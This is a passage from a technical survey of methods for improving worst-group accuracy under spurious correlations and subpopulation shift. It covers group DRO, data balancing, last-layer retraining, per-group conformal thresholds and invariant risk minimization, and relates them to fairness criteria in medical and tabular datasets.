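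MultiNLI is different because only about 7% of its training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model can't rely on those words for most pairs and has to learn the rest of the task anyway. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for such a mild spurious correlation. Cutting all six groups down to the size of the smallest leaves 4.4% of the data, whereas group DRO can shift the weights more flexibly. Worst-case optimization therefore seems to help when the spurious feature is rare and the task is hard, although the evidence comes from one dataset.

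On Waterbirds, by contrast, discarding nearly all the training images gave the best result in the table. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Idrissi and colleagues appear to have swapped the two kinds of bird in their table of counts.) Subsampling the groups leaves 56 images in each, or 224 in total. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which must have helped. Still, Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data.

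One explanation for why discarding data can help, given in the previous section, is that it changes how many examples a network has to memorize. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. A linear classifier that fits its training data perfectly tends to put its boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes, and a larger class has more extreme examples.

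Suppose the inputs in each class are single numbers that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −4 for the majority and +4 for the minority. The highest of 10,000 majority examples is typically near −0.1, and the lowest of 100 minority examples is near 1.5. The boundary then falls at about 0.7 instead of 0, which makes the minority's error rate roughly 14 times as high, though still tiny. Keeping only 100 examples of each class moves the boundary back to about 0. If the inputs instead had fixed upper and lower limits, extra examples would hardly extend the majority's range, and discarding them would make little difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes.

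### Choosing a model without group labels

All the accuracies in the table depend on group labels in the validation data, even for methods that don't use group labels in training. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy dropped. The drop ranged from 10.4 points for subsampling groups to 24.4 points for subsampling classes.

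Group DRO lost 14.9 points, falling to an average of 65.6%. Average-loss training reached 73.5% with group labels only in the validation data. On these datasets, knowing the groups was more useful for choosing between models than for training them. This is convenient because validation sets are much smaller than training sets, so fewer examples need labels. It also means that reports of success "without group labels" often omit the most important use of the labels.

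Another test supports the theory that large networks cancel the group weights. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, group DRO lost 10.3 points and reweighting groups lost 12, but subsampling groups lost 1.5. Subsampling discards examples, so they can't affect the network, whereas examples with low weights still can.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and healthcare data, training more than 10,000 models. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well as a partial substitute for using group labels, and it needs only the class labels already in the training data. This might help in a dataset like CelebA, where only 15% of the people are blond, because a model that misclassifies many of them can still have high average accuracy but will have low worst-class accuracy.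 However, men make up only about 6% of the blond class, so high accuracy on that class doesn't guarantee high accuracy on blond men.

Yang and colleagues also sorted subpopulation shifts by mechanism, and found that existing algorithms improve subgroup robustness only for certain types of shift. A method that does well on Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label, may therefore not help a group that is simply rare. They found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures, so the best method can depend on which measure the developer reports.

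Garg and colleagues try to avoid group labels. Their method repeatedly splits the examples into easy and hard branches, by whether the model classified them correctly, and gives each branch its own classifier. It stops splitting when accuracy on the worst inferred group drops too far. They report that the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men, and that worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of the best existing methods.

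### Retraining only the last layer

An image network has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose retraining only the last layer's weights. The developer first trains the whole network to minimize average loss, then fits a new last layer to a small set of examples that the network hasn't trained on, with equal numbers from every group. The second step is ordinary logistic regression and takes very little computing.

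Suppose a network has one feature for the background and one for the bird, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. If the weights are 2 and 1, a waterbird on land scores −2 + 1 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so fitting a new last layer pushes the background's weight towards zero and leaves both features unchanged. The same picture then scores about +1, and the network classifies it correctly.

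This can work only if the network has already learned the bird feature. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
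| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on images of waterbirds on land, and it performed poorly when the background was misleading. When the background was removed, it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained only on images of birds against grey backgrounds.

These networks had also trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was an easily recognized handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a digit from a harder pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. Even so, a new last layer could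 classify the bottom half well for digits and clothing. For cars and trucks, this worked only if the top half didn't match the label in some of the training images, but 1% was enough.

In these cases, the network had learned the features it needed, but its last layer gave them too little weight. A developer with such a network can retrain the last layer on a modest amount of labelled data instead of applying worst-case training to every layer. But if a network has learned nothing useful about a group, retraining the last layer can't help that group.

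In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) save several versions of a network during training, retrain the last layer of each, and only then choose between them, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy may have better features than its rivals. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Their training data have no group labels, but they use validation data with group labels both to retrain the last layer and to choose the version.

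The groups in the retraining set don't have to be exactly equal in size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained networks on 343 mixtures of four groups for each of four datasets. Many unbalanced mixtures did as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the change in the mixture that should raise average accuracy across groups fastest. In a synthetic version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without resampling, 36.6% after oversampling the small groups to equal shares, and 54.1% after oversampling to the mixture the formula recommended. They chose this starting mixture because the two approaches diverge there, so the gain is probably larger than usual. (Their figures for undersampling to equal shares can't all be right, since the worst group's accuracy is higher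 than the average across groups.) Unbalanced mixtures also worked for last-layer retraining, and using them could save money when minority-group examples are expensive to collect.

### Eight pictures per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and last-layer retraining with far less data. In eight of their nine settings, the training set had 800 images, with eight from each minority group, and the validation set had two from each minority group. The tasks ranged from judging the brightness of a square to finding cancer in tissue slides.

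They compared these two methods with three that use explanations of the network's decisions. Two of the three, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes the differences between images along that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to it.

The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), makes small changes to an image until the network's answer changes. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network's answer depended on something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. For example, if making a watermark more visible changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the network is trained on the altered image with the label "not smiling".

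The table gives averages over the nine settings.

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine settings, but higher mean accuracy in only five. RR-ClArC and CFKD did even better on average.

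Delzer and Bender's design put the two older methods, group DRO and last-layer retraining, at a disadvantage. Most of the networks had already fitted their training images perfectly before Delzer and Bender applied these methods, so there was little loss left for group DRO to reweight. They also retrained the last layer on images from the original training set, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using new ones. Last-layer retraining had some of its best results on a dataset of ovarian follicles, the only setting with plenty of minority examples (at least 93 training images in each group).

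CFKD could draw on information that the other methods lacked, because Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second network trained on balanced data. (Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.) The comparison shows that expert feedback on altered images can be very valuable when minority examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that CFKD makes better use of the same information.

The tiny validation sets were a problem for every method that depended on group labels. With two images from a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network can easily get both right by luck. Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy was often a poor guide to accuracy on new images. Group labels are therefore not enough for validation if the validation set contains hardly any members of the group.

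### When the minority group changes

Jo and colleagues tested their method for uncertainty within groups on a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all of those in the test data did.

Worst-group accuracy for group DRO was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary dataset. Progressive data expansion, which starts with a balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data, had been the most accurate method on the ordinary dataset, at 91.0%, but fell to 56.3%. Last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Jo and colleagues' own method fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%.

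Group DRO takes the data within each group as given, and no mixture of these training groups contains a blond man with glasses. A certification that the model was fair to blond men would therefore have been wrong for the blond men it later classified.

How much accuracy falls depends on what changes, however. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds in the smallest group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, slightly higher than the 90.6% on the ordinary dataset, because three species in the dataset have the wrong label. With the labels corrected, accuracy on the ordinary dataset was 94.1%, so the change of species lowered group DRO's accuracy by only about 2 points.

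### Measuring uncertainty group by group

A model can also serve a group badly when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Conformal prediction addresses this by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The developer uses held-out data to pick a threshold so that the set contains the true label, say, 90% of the time. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that in one setting the sets contained the true label for 89% of all test pictures but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

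It would be natural to expect group DRO or last-layer retraining to fix this, and they do help. But setting a separate threshold for each group helped more reliably. In a given setting, the worst group's coverage, meaning the share of its pictures whose set contains the true label, differed by up to 35.8 points between training methods when all groups shared a threshold. With separate thresholds, it differed by at most 2.4 points. (Octadion and colleagues call this step calibration, but it isn't the fairness condition of that name.)

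Separate thresholds for each group almost guarantee coverage close to the target, even for a poor model, because a set can include more labels. A set that contains both "landbird" and "waterbird" is always right but gives the user no information. Octadion and colleagues could compare robust training with average-loss training in six settings. In five of them, the worst group's sets were smaller, and therefore more informative, with robust training, though the researchers regard this as only a tendency. Separate thresholds also require the developer to know or predict the spurious feature of each new picture.

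### Spurious features that nobody has listed

Waterbirds tests a method on subpopulation shift but not on fairness. High worst-group accuracy on benchmarks like this can show that a method achieves the mathematical objective the two problems share, but it is little evidence that the method solves both in practice.

The benchmarks also require the spurious feature to be known in advance. With few exceptions, researchers name the background, gender or negation word before training, use it to define the groups, and use the same groups to choose and test the model. Good results show that developers can reduce a model's reliance on a feature they already know is a problem, but finding that feature may be harder in practice.

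Delzer and Bender tried to find it with spectral relevance analysis, which maps the parts of each image that influenced the network's decision and groups images with similar maps. They knew what they were looking for, adjusted many parameters and inspected the results by eye. Even so, they got usable group labels in only five of the nine settings. In one of those five, a task with watermarked faces, only six of the 30 pictures assigned to one minority group belonged there.

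For hair colour, the technique failed to separate men from women and often grouped the pictures by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender think background colour had become a second spurious feature in their small sample. CelebA doesn't label background colour, so they couldn't measure how badly it affected the network or whether any of the corrections had helped.

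## Worst-group training on real patients and populations

When the groups are patients of different ages or races, "fairness" can refer to two different aims. One is to close the gap between groups, as equalized odds requires. The other is to make the worst-served group as well off as possible, which is called minimax fairness. A model $h^*$ is minimax fair if no other model in the class $\mathcal H$ has a lower error on its worst group:

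$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{g}\ \epsilon_g(h).$$

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, take this definition from Diana and colleagues (2021). The definition is the group DRO objective, except that the developer can choose any measure for the error $\epsilon_g$. Nobody can usually tell whether a model has reached the minimum, so Zhang and colleagues call one model fairer than another if its worst-group error is lower.

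Several models can tie on this criterion. If older patients' error rate is 30% whatever the developer does, a model with a 10% error rate for younger patients is no better by the minimax standard than one with 30%. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, also require that no group could do better without another doing worse (Pareto efficiency), which rules out the second model.

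Closing the gap between groups and improving results for the worst-off group can favour different changes. Suppose a model detects disease in 90 of every 100 sick younger patients and 70 of every 100 sick older ones. One developer penalizes the difference until the model detects 65 in each group. This closes the gap by levelling down, which leaves even the older patients worse off. Another developer collects sharper images instead, and the model detects 94 and 74. The gap is still 20 points, but four more of every 100 sick older patients get a diagnosis. If false alarms stay the same, it's hard to see why anyone would prefer the first change.

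### Chest X-rays

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize 14 diagnostic labels in three public datasets of chest X-rays. They found gaps in true positive rates between groups of patients in every dataset. They examined attributes including sex, age, race and insurance type (a proxy for socioeconomic status), though not all four in every dataset.

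Zhang and colleagues tested whether training methods could help. They used two of those collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and three tasks: recognizing a collapsed lung, a fracture, or an X-ray with no finding at all. They compared average-loss training with nine alternatives:

- balancing the groups;
- training a separate model for each group;
- four methods that aim for equalized odds;
- group DRO, adversarially reweighted learning and Just Train Twice, which aim to help badly served groups or examples.

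They chose each method's settings by the worst group's AUC on validation data. No other method did significantly better than simple balancing for the worst group on any measure. Adversarially reweighted learning and Just Train Twice seemed to do worse, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate. Balancing sometimes improved on ordinary training, mainly in AUC.

For three of the equalized-odds methods, Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the fairness penalty. A large enough penalty eliminated the gaps in true and false positive rates between ethnic groups. But AUC dropped sharply, calibration got worse, and no group benefited, because any rise in a group's true positive rate came with a rise in its false positive rate. When they chose the penalty by worst-group AUC, it was too weak to close the gaps.

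Which group is worst off can also depend on the measure. In the no-finding task with a fixed threshold, the ordinary model classified both sick and healthy Black patients as healthy more often than their White counterparts, so it missed disease more often in Black patients but gave them false alarms less often. AUC and calibration error didn't differ significantly between the two groups. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group here must first decide which error matters more, and missing a disease is usually more dangerous.

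### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a similar comparison on electronic health records. Their largest dataset covered 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The models predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least a week, or return within 30 days of discharge. Two smaller datasets from intensive care units added two more tasks, both predicting death. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by age. They tested five versions of group DRO, as well as balancing, separate models, and choosing models by their worst group's performance.

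With few exceptions, ordinary average-loss training on all the data was best overall, for the worst group and for each group separately. The exceptions were mostly small improvements in calibration. For example, the ordinary model's predicted risk of death was off by an average of 0.65 percentage points for Black patients, of whom about 2% died. Balancing the groups cut that error roughly in half. DRO's few gains included a similar improvement for patients aged 75 to 89.

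DRO grouped by age made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. One likely reason is that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on how common the outcome is. If a model knows only that a fraction $p$ of a group dies, its expected loss is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Among patients aged 30 to 44, 0.61% died, which gives a loss of 0.037, compared with 4.1% and a loss of 0.170 among those aged 75 to 89. The oldest patients therefore start with more than four times the loss, so group DRO may concentrate on them even if the model already predicts their deaths as well as the records allow.

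In the ordinary model, the groups' losses followed the order of their death rates with few exceptions, but their AUCs did not. AUC was 0.73 for both the oldest patients and those aged 18 to 29, compared with 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44. The figure for the youngest group is imprecise because few of them died. The model therefore seems to serve patients under 30 well when judged by loss but badly when judged by AUC.

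One of the five versions of DRO subtracts the quantity above from each group's loss, an allowance like the one Słowik and Bottou proposed. When the groups were defined by age, this version did the least damage, and a version that gave more weight to groups with low AUC did the most.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DRO. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularization) for ordinary training and reused them for DRO, but in Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, group DRO needed much stronger regularization than usual. Pfohl and colleagues did, however, stop training early and tune several settings specific to DRO. They also note that DRO might help with smaller datasets, simpler models or more extreme imbalance.

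### Noise instead of shortcuts

Group DRO did much better on Waterbirds than on patients, and it helps to split each group's loss into two parts:

$$L_g(\theta)=N_g+E_g(\theta).$$

$N_g$ is the lowest loss any model could reach for the group with the available inputs and labels. $E_g$ is the rest of the group's loss, which better training could remove.

For waterbirds on land, $N_g$ is small because the bird is visible in the picture, and $E_g$ is large because the model relies on the background. Giving these pictures more weight can reduce $E_g$. For patients, much of the difference between groups may lie in $N_g$, which reweighting cannot change. If a flexible model can learn good predictions for every group at once, average-loss training reduces all the $E_g$ together and leaves little for DRO to improve.

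Wrong labels are one source of $N_g$. The labels in MIMIC-CXR come from a program that reads radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", and only 64.1% of those labels were correct. Accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, which matches the gap in the models' performance. Older patients often have several illnesses, so their reports may be harder for the program and the radiologist to classify.

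Suppose 10% of younger patients' labels and 30% of older patients' labels are wrong at random. A model that is right about every patient would have a measured error rate of 10% for the young and 30% for the old. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the older group, although the model makes no mistakes on those patients. The test labels contain the same errors, so the accuracy gap measured on them would also be false.

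Outcomes can be harder to predict for some groups even when the labels are correct, for instance because the records omit important health information. The remedy then is to collect more informative data. Zhang and colleagues advise that "not all gaps need to be corrected", since a task may be inherently harder for some patients and forcing equal performance could leave everyone worse off.

Reweighting is also a poor remedy for small samples, which raise $E_g$ rather than $N_g$. The Stanford data include 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 160 died in hospital. DRO can give those deaths more weight in training, but it can't add the information that another thousand cases would. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a group may require more data from that group, or extra measurements that make its outcomes easier to predict.

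### Ordinary decision trees

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tables of data about people, with a row for each person and columns for facts such as age and occupation. They trained more than 340,000 configurations on tasks that included predicting income, diabetes and reoffending. In each dataset they formed four groups from two attributes, usually race and sex.

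The tree-based models combine many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of simple questions, such as whether they are over 40. In gradient boosting, the method used by XGBoost, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Gardner and colleagues trained these models to minimize average loss, with no adjustment for any group, yet they matched or beat the robust and fairness-enhancing methods on worst-group accuracy. Other methods had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO and chi-square DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

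Trees also took far less compute time. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, or roughly seven seconds each, while 3,250 chi-square DRO runs took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

The choice of validation measure also mattered less for trees. Gardner and colleagues selected models by CVaR, the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. DRO models selected this way had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than the models with the best overall accuracy, while XGBoost models stayed close to the best. Selecting a DRO model by the kind of loss it was designed to reduce may therefore lead to more mistakes in the worst group.

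This is good evidence about what to use on tabular personal data, but weaker evidence about DRO itself. All the DRO methods used neural networks, because they need a model that can be trained with gradients, and ordinary neural networks often do worse than trees on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model and the training objective. They think the trees are probably robust because they perform well overall.

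### When the outcome is part of the group

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) report what looks like the opposite result for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Such a network receives a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts another row's label by attending to some of those rows more than others.

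The method first clusters the training rows within each class and treats each cluster as a group. It then applies group DRO to a small part of the network that controls this attention, changing only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the foundation model TabPFN. The next table compares this method with others on five benchmarks and on US census income data from three states, where the attributes are race and sex.

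| Worst-group accuracy | Five benchmarks | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| *No true group labels* | | |
| XGBoost | 46.03% | 66.05% |
| TabPFN, unchanged | 47.94% | 66.80% |
| TabPFN with DRO, estimated groups | 72.57% | 71.06% |
| *True group labels* | | |
| TabPFN with DRO | 73.66% | 77.24% |
| Group DRO, network trained from scratch | 71.79% | 78.00% |
| Foundation model with group-balanced context | 72.00% | 76.09% |

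On the five benchmarks, the new method with estimated groups is 0.8 points ahead of group DRO with true labels, which is less than the variation between runs. But many attributes in these benchmarks, such as whether someone shops online on a weekend or the month of a taxi ride, have little to do with fairness. On the census data, group DRO with true labels is 7 points ahead. TabPFN gains 6 points from true labels, so the clusters are evidently a poor substitute for groups defined by race and sex.

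XGBoost does so much worse here than in Gardner and colleagues' comparison partly because Kim and colleagues define groups by both attribute and outcome. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 people in each racial group have a high income. Model A identifies 60 of them and wrongly labels 20 other people as high-income, so it makes 110 mistakes. Model B identifies 120 and wrongly labels 150 others, so it makes 180 mistakes.

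| Worst-group accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by race | 89% | 82% |
| Groups defined by race and income | 40% | 80% |

Neither model treats the races differently. B does better on the second definition because it predicts the rarer outcome more readily. That might be an improvement when screening for a disease but not when accusing people of fraud, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

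Results on CheXpert suggest that the rarity of the outcome can matter more than demographic groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report worst-group accuracy of 41.7% for average-loss training and about 70% for group DRO with labels for either race or gender. Retraining only the classifier on balanced classes, without group labels, gave 74.6%. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to about 81% with group DRO and 79% with balanced classes.

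Balancing the classes isn't always enough, though. When Kim and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight while fine-tuning TabPFN, worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks was only 48.35%. But balancing the groups in a foundation model's context did about as well as group DRO, much as simple group balancing did on the image benchmarks.

The gain on CheXpert seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that group DRO didn't help on chest X-rays, but the results may differ because the studies used different measures. Lowering the predicted risk at which a model reports a disease lets it correctly identify more sick patients, which can greatly raise worst-group accuracy. But lowering this threshold doesn't change AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

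On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, average-loss training already reached 93.3% worst-group accuracy, which left little room for improvement. When Gourabathina and colleagues tuned the methods without group labels, CVaR reached 88.7% and Just Train Twice only 67.2%.

### What a worst-group guarantee covers

DRO's guarantee concerns the worst group's loss, so a defender can reply that it was never meant to close gaps between groups. Zhang and colleagues, despite their negative results, see several advantages in targeting the worst group. A developer can turn a minimax-fair model into one with equal performance by deliberately making it worse for the other groups, while the reverse is much harder. Enforcing equalized odds also tends to change the risk level at which the model in effect recommends treatment, which may then no longer match clinical guidelines.

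This is a good answer to the objection that gaps remain after DRO, but it doesn't address the results on X-rays and hospital records, where researchers measured the worst group's performance directly and found little or no improvement. A defender could still argue that minimax fairness is the right goal and that ordinary training already comes close to it on these data, which may well be true but would mean that DRO adds little.

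The guarantee also covers only the groups the developer lists. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population of two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either average-loss training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some DRO solution is worse for the omitted group than average-loss training.

With two groups, this happens because average-loss training minimizes a weighted average of the two losses, so any model with a lower loss for the listed group must have a higher loss for the other. With more groups, the theorem doesn't imply that every omission does harm. But if a hospital lists only racial groups, DRO could still make its model worse for the oldest patients.

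## Invariance across environments as a fairness condition

Unlike group DRO, invariant learning is meant for domains that are absent from training, such as a hospital with a new type of scanner. The developer collects data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, and trains a model to rely only on relationships that hold in all of them, hoping they will also hold in new ones.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, pointed out that fairness researchers were already using much of the same mathematics. Their paper, first posted in 2020 as *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, is the most explicit statement of the formal claim. They write $e$ for either an example's environment or a person's demographic group. The table below is based on theirs and adds minimax fairness from the previous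 section.

| Aim of training | Name if $e$ is an environment | Name if $e$ is a demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same average loss for every $e$ | Risk extrapolation | Equal group losses |
| Lowest possible value of the largest loss | Group DRO | Minimax fairness |
| The same, with $e$ unknown | DRO | Fairness without demographics |
| Same expected label for a given representation | Invariant risk minimization | Group sufficiency |
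| Same expected prediction for a given true label | Conditional adversarial training | Equalized odds |

Each row is a separate equivalence, and the rows can conflict. For instance, sufficiency and equalized odds can't in general both hold. "Fairness is robustness" therefore covers several claims, and anyone who borrows a method from the other field has to choose a row.

The two fields also use $e$ for different purposes. In fairness work, the listed groups are usually the ones the developer cares about, whereas in domain generalization the listed environments are only a sample, and the developer cares about the unlisted ones.

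### A rule that works in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a model that tells cows from camels by the colour of the landscape. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which removes this clue about which feature to rely on.

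Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi(x)$, which turns the input into features, and a final rule, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation is invariant if the same final rule is the best one in every environment. With the usual losses, the best prediction is the expected label, so the condition becomes

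$$\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e]=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e']$$

for all environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three random variables. $X_1$ has variance $s$. The label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise that also has variance $s$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. So $X_1$ causes the label, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The value of $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

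When predictions have the form $aX_1+bX_2$, both average-loss training and group DRO rely mostly on $X_2$, because it is so close to $Y$. Group DRO picks the best rule for the noisier environment, with $a\approx0.05$ and $b\approx0.95$, which has mean squared errors of 0.93 and 0.95 in the two environments. The rule that predicts $Y=X_1$ has much larger errors, 10 and 20, but it is the best rule that uses only $X_1$ in both environments.

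If the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ later breaks, so that $X_2$ is always a million, group DRO's predictions are off by about 950,000, while the invariant rule's errors stay the same. But if the link holds and the two environments are demographic groups, the invariant rule's worst-group loss is 21 times as high as group DRO's. Invariance and minimax fairness can therefore lead to different choices of model from the same data.

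Checking the invariance condition directly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. In their practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi(x)$ is the prediction itself, $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and training solves

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The penalty depends on how the loss in each environment changes when every prediction is multiplied by a number $w$. If the slope of the loss at $w=1$ is zero, no small rescaling would help in that environment. The penalty is large when the slope is far from zero, because a final rule fitted to that environment alone would then have a lower loss there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

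In the example with three numbers, a little algebra shows that the slope is zero when

$$s\,(a+2b-a^2-2ab-2b^2)=b^2.$$

This equation must hold for both $s=10$ and $s=20$. Doubling $s$ doubles the left side and leaves the right side unchanged, so both sides must be zero. Then $b=0$ and $a=a^2$, so $a$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $a=0$ predicts zero for everybody and has a higher loss, so with a large enough $\lambda$, training selects the rule $Y=X_1$.

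### From invariance to sufficiency

To get from IRM to fairness, replace the representation by a single score $R$ and the environment by a demographic group $A$. If $Y=1$ means that an applicant repays a loan, the invariance condition becomes

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=\Pr(Y=1\mid R=r,A=b),$$

which is sufficiency. This is the closest match in the table, and Creager and colleagues conclude that with a single score, the IRMv1 penalty minimizes the gap in sufficiency between groups.

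That claim is a little too strong, because sufficiency must hold at every score, whereas the penalty depends on only one slope per group. Suppose half of each group has a score of 0.3 and half has 0.6. In group 1, 30% of people with the lower score repay and 60% of those with the higher score do, as predicted. In group 2, 50% repay at either score. With squared loss, group 2's slope is still zero, because the underestimate at the low score cancels the overestimate at the high one when each is multiplied by its score ($0.2\times0.3=0.1\times0.6$). The penalty is therefore zero for both groups, even though sufficiency fails at both scores.

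Even with a perfect penalty, a model that scores applicants entirely by sex could satisfy IRM with the two sexes as environments. Suppose 90% of men and 10% of women in the training data repay, and a lender gives every man a score of 0.9 and every woman 0.1. Sufficiency holds trivially because no score occurs in both groups, and the IRMv1 penalty is also zero.

To make a model ignore sex, the developer needs environments in which the link between sex and repayment differs, such as two regions where women repay at different rates. These environments are not the demographic groups, since each contains both men and women. Substituting "group" for "environment" therefore gives the right formula for sufficiency but does not provide a way to stop a model from using the group.

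### Inferring the environments

Developers often have no environment labels. Creager and colleagues' method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), creates them in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by minimizing average loss.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments with an invariant method or with group DRO.

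If the reference model relies only on a shortcut, the worst division puts the examples that the shortcut labels correctly in one environment and those it labels incorrectly in the other. The shortcut then predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so the new model incurs a large penalty for using it.

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on a coloured-digit task that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed. The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data.

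| Accuracy on coloured digits | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM, original environments | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL with IRM | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Average-loss, colour removed | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL's lead over IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, so the more interesting result is that EIIL did as well without environment labels. Inferred environments might also be better than the original ones because they can differ more. Among digits of the same colour, the share with a given label differs by only 10 percentage points between the original environments, but by 100 points if EIIL divides the images by whether colour matches the label.

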